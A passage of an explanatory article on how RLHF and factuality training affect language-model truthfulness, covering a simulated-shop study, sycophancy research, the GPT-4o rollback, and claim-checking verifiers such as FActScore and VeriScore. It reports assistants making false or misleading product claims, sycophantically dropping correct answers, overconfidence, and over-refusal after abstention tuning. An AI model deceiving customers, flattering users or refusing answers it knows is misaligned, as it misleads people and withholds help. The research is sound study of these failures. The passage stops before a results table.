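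In each scenario the customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers controlled what the assistant's information stated about that feature in the cheapest product: that the product had it, that it lacked it, or nothing at all. Another language model then classified the assistant's claims. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows:

| What the assistant's information stated | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
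|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the assistant called the feature unknown in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% after. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold. Under the formula above, a reward advantage of about $3\beta$ would produce this increase.

Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the products. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to a statement being true. They compared this with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined a Bullshit Index:

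$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

Here $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the model's claims and the probabilities. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the probabilities. An index near 0 means the claims either follow the probabilities closely or reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions held up better than its claims to customers, so the training seems to have changed what the model reports more than what it can recall.

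The shop setting accounts for much of the size of these effects. Training rewarded immediate satisfaction, customers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want, and they could not check whether it did. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF increased "paltering", meaning true statements that mislead, by only 7.9 percentage points, compared with 57.8 in the shop. People also disagreed widely about what counts as paltering or empty rhetoric, so those figures are less reliable than the count of false claims.

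Replacing approval with fact-checking would not prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, if the verifier checks each claim alone. For example, an investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk, and the verifier would accept this. After RLHF, paltering harmed the customers' decisions in the shop more than unsupported claims did.

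### An early fall on TruthfulQA

Before these experiments, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had asked what ordinary preference data does to a model's accuracy. They trained small open models from the Pythia family on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They then tested the models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. An early version of the paper gives these accuracies for the two largest models:

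| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. For the 6.9B model, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 12.3 of the 13.7 points lost by the end of RLHF.

A later version of the paper, which tests a slightly different set of models, also attributes most of the loss to supervised fine-tuning. The average fall in truthfulness is given as 25% in the text but described as "slightly decreases" in a figure caption. The 25% is probably a relative change, because the paper's 31% improvement on an ethics test matches its error rates (56.8% before, 38.3% and 40.3% after) only if it is relative too. For a model that starts at 38%, a relative fall of 25% is about 9.5 points, so the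 caption understates the loss.

It is less clear how much of the loss reflects false beliefs. The questions had about five options each, so the 2.8B model's 10.2% is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues asked the models to repeat the correct option, and a model that gave a conversational reply instead would score zero on that question. They suggest that the preference data contained too little about truthfulness to improve it. The result is mainly of historical interest now, but it illustrates the risk of blaming RLHF for damage that an earlier stage may have done.

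### Agreeing with the user

A rater who holds a mistaken view may prefer an answer that confirms it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked this preference to sycophancy. The five AI assistants they studied adjusted their answers to users' stated views, gave way on factual matters and repeated users' mistakes. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

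On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that users can like an update that its developer soon regards as a mistake.

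Later measurements suggest that preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each training stage. Three benchmarks measured whether a model dropped a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or validated and protected the user's self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

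OLMo 3 7B's agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in the released model, after a further stage of RLVR. Rewarding a model for verified answers to some questions evidently doesn't stop it from agreeing with users on others.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each training dataset activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside the models. The highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. As they acknowledge, this suggests where the sycophancy came from but does not prove it. They also did not test classic RLHF. All three models were trained with DPO or a close relative, and GPT-4o supplied most of the preference judgements for Tülu 3. The findings therefore provide little evidence about a model trained on millions of users' thumbs-up ratings.

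Other studies have placed the origin of sycophancy at almost every stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this disagreement comes from counting only how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on how much a user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the model's lead, which is the log of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's. If the model gives its answer 90% and the suggested one 5%, its lead is 2.9, and a claim that reduces this lead by 2.0 leaves the answer unchanged. A model that starts at 50% and 30% has a lead of only 0.5, so a claim with half that effect changes its answer.

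Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models, from pretrained to released, on four multiple-choice datasets. Some prompts contained a wrong claim from the user, a stranger or a professor, and in some of these the speaker admitted to being almost always wrong. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to the professor than to an unreliable source, and later training changed how strong this deference was.

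The models' tendency to back down in conversation had a different origin. When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every model with later training dropped correct answers more often. If the objection named an alternative, most of the models with later training abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. This looks more like compliance than weighing evidence, since someone weighing evidence would presumably hold on longer to an answer they were sure of.

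These findings seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. But they used SycEval, a benchmark in which rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to an argument with a citation, and another model judges the written replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also criticises SycEval for varying the timing and strength of the objection at once. Yao and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly, so their evidence on simple objections is cleaner, though it covers only multiple-choice questions.

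Sycophancy can also come from the tone developers want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used supervised fine-tuning to make five models warmer, and their 2025 preprint reported error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The training used no reward model, so the errors came from the style of the demonstrations. People who write demonstrations can introduce the same preference for pleasing answers that raters do.

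### Where accuracy improved

InstructGPT is often cited as evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that it invented content 21% of the time in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

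Both comparisons are with a model that had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT in January 2022 also gives results for the stage in between, with slightly different totals:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

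Supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's invented content, but RLHF then more than doubled it. The same round of RLHF improved the model on another measure of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, nearly doubling its score after supervised fine-tuning had not helped.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) also found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, but much better afterwards. Its average score on a set of exams, however, hardly changed, rising from 73.7% to 74.0%. This fits the idea that RLHF mostly changes which learned claims a model states, such as the correction to a myth rather than the myth itself.

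OpenAI had also aimed the training at factual errors. It collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and gathered extra comparisons on them for the reward model. To reduce invented content, it used GPT-4 to find unsupported statements and rewrite the answers without them, then trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. The gains are therefore stronger evidence for preference training that includes checked facts than for training on general approval. Developers reported these results about their own models, and outsiders could not repeat the training.

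Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have effectively reduced false statements. This is consistent with the experiments above, because a fully trained model can be much more truthful than a pretrained model that merely continues text, even if optimising for approval has made its remaining errors more convincing.

### Confidence after RLHF

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 afterwards.

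The formula for the optimal model suggests why. A calibrated model might give one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 1.0 higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal model gives that answer a probability of about 95%. It now produces the better answer more often, but it is overconfident, because that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Li and colleagues found a related narrowing. Perplexity, which is lower when a model's output is more predictable, fell from 6.38 to 6.10 for Llama 7B after supervised fine-tuning and to 5.72 after RLHF with PPO.

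This kind of overconfidence is partly reversible. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of an RLHF model by adjusting its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together. This works only to the extent that the reward has sharpened the probabilities evenly, so it cannot undo a preference for a particular false answer.

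Calibrated probabilities also do not guarantee honest wording. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it begins every reply with "The answer is", a reader cannot tell that three in ten are wrong. If raters prefer unhedged answers, RLHF can remove the hedges even where the model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty.

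### What decides the direction

Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward based on the true answers or, for programs, on passing the full set of tests. This comes close to a direct test of what makes RLHF mislead people. Correctness rose, and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The algorithm was the same, so the damage in the main experiment came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

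Human ratings fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how many raters check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false answer sounds better than a true one, and that raters prefer it 73% of the time if they don't check and 5% of the time if they do. If 20% of raters check, the false answer wins 59% of comparisons. With both answers starting at 50% and $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimal model gives the false answer 68% of the time. If 60% of raters check, that falls to 18%. The model favours the true answer once more than about a third of raters check.

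When a false answer wins about half of its comparisons, strong optimisation turns small differences in win rate into large differences in how often the model gives that answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model gives the false answer 88% of the time if it wins 55% of comparisons, but 12% of the time if it wins 45%. In this example, raising the share of raters who check answers from 26% to 41% is enough to cause that drop. Developers can raise this share by giving raters evidence to check against, or they can score facts separately from approval.

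Most of the results fit this account. Customers in the simulated shop could not check what they were told, and false claims rose sharply. Many of the myths in TruthfulQA are familiar enough for an educated rater to recognise, and both InstructGPT and GPT-4 improved on them. The exception is InstructGPT's invented content, which increased during RLHF even though the raters had the source text. Ouyang and colleagues had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have noticed some inventions and still preferred the fuller answer. Being able to check improves accuracy only if raters take the time to check and then count errors heavily.

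Even careful raters cannot solve the whole problem, because the reward model has to score answers they never saw, normally without looking anything up. It can recognise a familiar myth, but it can identify a wrong birthday for an obscure person only if it has learned the right one. It can still learn from careful ratings that exact dates for obscure people are often wrong, which would make the language model more cautious about such questions.

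## Choosing a source of verification

Preference training seems to improve accuracy mainly where raters can check what they read. A developer who wants a more direct truth signal has to choose a verifier. Any verifier will sometimes reject true statements and accept false ones. Speed and price matter too, because in reinforcement learning the verifier has to score every response the model writes.

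### Reference answers

The simplest verifier compares a response with a stored answer. If the answer has a fixed form, a rule is enough. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) scored GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by checking for an exact match with the right option or with "I don't know". For PopQA, whose short questions have free-form answers, they used GPT-4.1 to label each answer as correct, incorrect or abstaining.

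A rule takes almost no compute to apply, but it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) compared two systems' lists of factual claims and found 23.7% agreement with exact matching and 71.6% with a grading model that allowed for paraphrase. The gap should be much smaller for names and dates, which people can write in only a few ways.

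Reference answers work only for questions that someone has already answered, and the stored answer may be wrong or out of date.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography has no single right answer to compare it with, and one verdict on the whole text would be too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that even single sentences by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information 40% of the time. Most verifiers for long answers therefore check atomic claims, each containing one piece of information.

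In this short biography of an imaginary botanist, every claim is true except the one about the prize: "Elsa Varn was a botanist, born in 1921. She taught at Uppsala and wrote a guide to alpine mosses. She won a national science prize in 1963 and kept bees."

The verifier first extracts six claims, about Elsa Varn's profession, birth year, teaching post, book, prize and bees. It then makes each claim self-contained, changing "She kept bees" to "The botanist Elsa Varn kept bees", because a search for the original wording would be useless. Next it retrieves evidence, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search. Finally, a language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

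### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. In defining the score, they assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies but much less so for contested subjects.

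FActScore extracts every statement and doesn't resolve pronouns. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which a verifier can't check without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaces Wikipedia with web search and adds a step to rewrite vague claims and another to drop irrelevant ones. With GPT-4, these steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims when run one after another, and the fixed parts of their prompts alone cost about $1.70. SAFE also split a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Splitting like this makes one statement count several times in the final score.

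VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning events or states that a reliable source could confirm. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and checks the claim against up to ten results. In 360 judgements, annotators preferred SAFE's claims 26 times. However, their instructions favoured lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

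Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared all three. The last row shows how often each method accepted claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported:

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All statements | All statements, then a relevance filter | Verifiable claims only |
| Vague references | Left as they are | Separate rewriting step | Resolved during extraction |
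| Evidence | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search |
| Average searches per response | 35.9 | 106.9 | 19.2 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 47% | 66% | 50% |

A verifier that accepts half of the unsupported claims does little to prevent invented facts, though these rates also depend on the language model that runs each method. Zheng and colleagues' own verifier groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the results. It needed about three searches per response and accepted 36% of the unsupported claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact also skips searches for high-confidence claims, and it reads longer passages because search snippets often contain too little information.

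### Unsupported claims that are true

Suppose the search confirms four claims about Elsa Varn but finds nothing about her bees, which only a parish newsletter ever mentioned. The measured precision is 4/6, or 0.67, although the true precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The low score matters less than the way the model can raise it:

| Version of the biography | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|
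| All six claims | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Without the false prize | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Without the true claim about bees | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

When the verifier can't find evidence for a true claim, deleting that claim raises the score as much as deleting a false one. For example, a model may assign a 90% probability to a claim, while the verifier finds evidence for true claims of that kind only half the time. If the verifier never accepts a false claim, this one passes 45% of the time. A well-documented claim to which the model assigns only a 60% probability passes 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours the claim that is more likely to be false, and over many updates the model learns to leave out rare facts even when it could state them correctly.

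Missing evidence is common. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176, contradicted 9 and was inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category, so 94% of the claims in that category were unresolved rather than refuted. For example, even an extensive search found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era.

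Min and colleagues found a real case like that of the bees. A biography stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper confirmed this, but its article on Arbore didn't mention it, and an annotator marked the claim as not supported. ChatGPT's measured precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Real error surely explains much of this fall, but shorter articles on obscure people may account for some of it.

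A verifier can instead penalise only contradictions, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier does. The claim about bees would then pass, but so would most invented claims about obscure people, because too little is written about them to contradict the claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues also dropped training prompts for which they had retrieved fewer than three documents. This avoids verdicts based on little evidence, but presumably removes many prompts about the rare subjects on which models make the most errors.

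### The cost of checking during training

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Automatic checking isn't always much cheaper. Running VeriScore with commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 responses, or about $2.60 each. Song and colleagues later trained free models to replace them.

The other obstacle is the time verification takes. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore calls a language model 14 times to extract the claims, searches 23 times, and calls a model 23 more times to judge the claims. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds, mostly on the language models and about a fifth on the searches.

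VeriFastScore cuts the average time from 104 to 23 seconds by using whole sentences as search queries, then extracting and judging all the claims in a single pass. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, but these averages give about 4.5. VeriFastScore is also less accurate. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. Rajendhran and colleagues still consider it poorly suited to RLHF because of the delay.

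Running the steps in parallel saves more time. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reduced VeriScore's time from two minutes to less than five seconds per response, using a pool of Llama 3.3 70B models. Chen, Asai and colleagues downloaded relevant web pages before training and compared each full response with them in one pass, without extracting claims. Their method processed two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time.

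Running searches in parallel is faster but no cheaper. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of a web-search judge for a training run with 32,768 responses per step. At $35 per thousand searches and one search per response, 300 steps would cost $344,064. Searching for each claim separately would multiply that cost. The paper's alternative, a reward read from the model's internal activity, cost $3,818 for the same number of steps.

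### Human raters with quotations

Before these automatic methods, researchers tried to make human rating more reliable by showing raters evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and attached passages to its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with exact quotations. Raters could then judge an answer against its evidence instead of researching the subject themselves.

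People can judge claims against search results fairly consistently. When three of Song and colleagues' annotators judged the same 50 claims this way, all three agreed on 82% of them. A rater who reads the evidence can also notice when a quotation is relevant but doesn't establish the claim, which a simple word match would miss.

When a model chooses the quotations that support its answer, a rater may never see the evidence against it. The source may also be wrong, and GopherCite's developers acknowledged that a claim can have supporting evidence without being true. A citation also doesn't help unless somebody reads the source. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity AI, a search-based assistant, gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

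Both projects trained reward models on their raters' judgements. These models can learn what well-supported answers look like, but they may still give a high score to a convincing answer based on a misleading quotation.

### A model's agreement with itself

Another option is to check a model's answers against each other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for one person, which suggests guessing even to someone who doesn't know the right date. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TTRL, a method that turns such agreement into a reward by treating the most common answer as correct. This needs no search or stored answers, and GRPO already generates several responses to each prompt that can be compared.

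Agreement fails as a check when the model repeats the same mistake. A model that always gives the same wrong date passes every time. More samples can also make the check worse. If a model gives one wrong date 60% of the time and the right date 40% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is wrong 85% of the time. Rewarding agreement then makes the model more likely to give the wrong date.

Asking a model to judge claims from memory has a similar weakness. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own biographies without sources, its verdicts gave a precision of 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. With passages from Wikipedia, the estimate fell to 65.1%. The passages corrected most of the overestimate because they didn't contain the model's errors.

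Newer models are better judges, but they still make confident mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol to check responses for factual errors without giving it any evidence. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound responses, was about 82%. Across all the kinds of error they tested, it stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

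External evidence also worked better in training experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues. Their 14-billion-parameter model started with a factual precision of 28.6% on Factory, a benchmark of difficult long-form questions. Rewarding the model's own confidence raised this to 29.4%, while rewarding its FActScore raised it to 35.1%. Agreement is therefore more useful for detecting guesses than for establishing facts.

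### A truthfulness model with an offline checklist

Li, Wang and colleagues' own method searches for documents before training begins. For each training question, the starting model writes eight answers, and a second model extracts their claims. A verifier then compares each claim with ten documents from a local copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

After duplicates and trivial details are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for that question. A smaller truthfulness model learns from both the supported and refuted claims to score a claim without looking anything up. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends partly on how well the response covers the checklist and partly on the truthfulness model's scores for the response's claims.

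The preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results. With parallel processing, scoring a response then takes 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. A full training step spends 127 seconds on the factual reward instead of 1,056. (That is about 8.3 times faster, although the paper gives the reduction as 5.4-fold.)

This method treats missing evidence more carefully than VeriScore does, because it excludes unresolved claims instead of labelling them false. But the truthfulness model then gets no training examples of such claims, so its scores for rare facts may be unreliable. The checklist also contains only facts that the starting model could already produce. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's existing knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, a risk that the labels from Wikipedia reduce but can't eliminate.

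### Matching the signal to the task

Summaries of a given document are relatively easy to verify because the verifier has the source, but two verifiers with the same overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested judges on answers and summaries based on supplied sources. GPT-6 Sol and pplx, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, both reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty responses and rejected 28.8% of the sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and rejected 3.2%. Used as a reward, GPT-6 Sol would penalise many faithful summaries, and pplx would accept many unfaithful ones.

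Medical advice is harder to verify because much of it isn't a factual claim. VeriScore is designed to skip advice, so it could confirm every fact about a drug but not whether the patient should take it. FActScore weights all facts equally, so a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong approval date. Clinicians consulting current guidelines are probably the best judges of the advice, with automatic checks for the individual facts.

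| Task | Suitable signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | Reference answer, matched by a rule or a grading model | Gives full marks to lucky guesses |
| Biography | Claim-by-claim web search, or an offline checklist and truthfulness model if search is too slow | Discourages true facts that are poorly documented |
| Medical advice | Clinicians' ratings with current guidelines at hand | Too slow and expensive to score every training response |
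| Summary of a given document | Grading model that compares the summary with the document | Accepts errors that the document itself contains |

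## Training on fact-checked examples and preference pairs

A slow verifier is less of an obstacle if developers finish running it before training starts. The 300-step reinforcement learning run in the earlier estimate would need almost 10 million verdicts. Checking four answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes only 40,000 verdicts, which developers can reuse in later runs. They can then train on the checked data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a related loss.

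### Ranking a model's own answers by their facts

In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, whose approach later work followed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as scoring a model's responses with FActScore, building preference pairs from the scores and training on the pairs with DPO. A second version of FactTune needs no outside source. It turns each claim into a question, samples the model's answers, and scores the claim higher if the answers agree. Tian and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with FactTune had a factual error rate 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than Llama-2-chat, Meta's own RLHF version.

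The imaginary botanist Elsa Varn, with her four documented facts, undocumented bees and false prize, can serve as an example again. Suppose the model writes four biographies of her:

| Answer | Content | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The four documented facts, the bees and the false prize | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| B | The four documented facts and the bees | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
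| C | The four documented facts, the false prize and three more inventions | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| D | Her profession and birth year | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Any two answers with different scores can form a pair. Take B as the preferred answer $y_w$ and C as the rejected one $y_l$. If $\Delta = g_\theta(x, y_w) - g_\theta(x, y_l)$ is the gap that training has opened between them so far, a DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

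$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Before the first update, the model is identical to its starting point, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.05. Suppose that later updates have raised the log-probability of B by 2 and lowered that of C by 3. The gap is then 5, the loss is 0.474 and the factor has shrunk to 0.038, so the same pair now has a weaker effect.

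The second term in the bracket covers every token of C, true or false. C also gives the right birth year, and the update makes that true sentence less likely along with the invented claims, unless B has the same words at the same point. Ranking by precision also favours short answers. D has the highest score of the four, so a developer who pairs the best answer with the worst will train the model to give only two facts.

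### Treating factual prompts differently

FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) first classifies each prompt as fact-seeking or not, because factual precision is not a useful way to rank responses to some prompts, such as a request for a poem. For supervised fine-tuning, it uses the model's own generations as target responses to fact-seeking prompts and human-written responses for the other prompts. Using the model's own generations avoids the harm of fine-tuning on facts the model does not know. For DPO, FLAME ranks responses to fact-seeking prompts by factual precision and the rest by a reward for following instructions.

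The published FLAME model reached a FActScore of 47.9% on biographies. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares two responses, it won 51.2% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the factual training did not seem to reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME independently, they reproduced the factual gain but not the finding that helpfulness stayed the same.

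The classifier has to put each prompt in one of two categories, although many requests belong in both. A birthday speech about the year someone's grandmother was born should be charming and get that year's events right. If the classifier treats it as a creative request, the ranking includes no check on the events.

### Good and bad labels

FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response rather than preference pairs. Up to a weight, the KTO loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta[g_\theta - z])$ for a good response and $1 - \sigma(\beta[z - g_\theta])$ for a bad one. Here $g_\theta$ is the response's gain in log-probability during training, and $z$ estimates how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. The loss therefore falls when a good response gains more probability than the model's overall movement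 would explain, or when a bad one gains less.

The labels depend on a score that counts detail as well as precision. If the verifier supports $S$ of a response's $T$ claims, precision is $P = S/T$ and recall is $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported facts that earns full marks. Their harmonic mean is

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

FactAlign sets $K$ to 100, takes the verdicts from SAFE, and calls a response good if its score is above the model's own average.

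A $K$ of 5 is more sensible for biographies as short as Elsa Varn's. A then scores 0.73, B 0.80, C 0.62 and D 0.57. The average is 0.68, so A and B count as good, and D, previously the best answer, is now the worst. With $K$ at 100, A, B and C all score between 0.074 and 0.076, while D scores 0.039. This puts C above the average, so KTO would make it more likely despite its four invented claims.

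Length also has a large effect on this score. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has an F1@100 of 0.25, and one with 45 out of 60 has 0.56, although both have 75% precision. A model's F1@100 can therefore rise just because it writes longer answers.

Huang and Chen also label individual sentences. They add a sentence-level term to the loss, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the sentence labels. Training can then discourage one bad sentence in a good response. Sentence labels are still fairly coarse, though. If A ends with "She won a national science prize in 1963 and kept bees", one label has to cover a false claim and a true one.

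FactAlign reported a gain of 24.8 points in F1@100 after three rounds of training. It reported a loss of 0.41 points without its general-domain training data, so the factual objective was not enough by itself. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the released model improved, but found no improvement when they retrained without that data.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Ranking answers doesn't help much if all of them are wrong. Refusal-aware tuning addresses this by changing the demonstrations. Developers ask the model questions with known answers, keep its correct responses, replace the wrong ones with refusals, and fine-tune the model on the result. R-Tuning (2024) and the "knowledge probing" that Meta used for Llama 3 both work roughly this way.

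The weakness of knowledge probing is that it makes models too cautious. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) applied it to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 6.9%, but right answers also fell, from 77.0% to 64.3%. A single wrong answer during data collection is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, and the refusal that replaces it doesn't show the model how to tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

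Altinisik and colleagues' method, VeriFY, trains a model to check its answer before deciding whether to give it or abstain. For each training question, the model writes an answer. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then writes a probing question about the same fact. If the answer to "What is the capital of Canada?" was Toronto, the probe might be "Which country has Toronto as its capital?" The smaller model answers the probe without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again, this time seeing the probe. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The training example ends with the answer if they do and with an abstention if they don't.

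In one training example, the question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower. When probed about which leader held office in the year the strip began, it correctly names Truman, and it repeats Truman in its revised answer. Because the first and revised answers disagree, the rule is to end the example with a statement that the model doesn't have sufficient knowledge, even though the check had produced the correct answer.

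Ordinary fine-tuning on this example would also train the model to write "Eisenhower". VeriFY divides each example into stages $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and marks a stage with $H_j = 1$ if it contains a false answer. The version called minimal masking leaves those stages out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM}} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j = 0}\;\sum_{t \in s_j} \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x, s_{<j}, t_{<})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens $t$ of a stage, each conditioned on the prompt $x$, the earlier stages $s_{<j}$ and the stage's earlier tokens $t_<$. The false answer stays in the context, so the model learns how to respond to it without learning to produce it. Span masking is stricter and drops everything up to and including the last false stage.

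These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, as shares of all questions:

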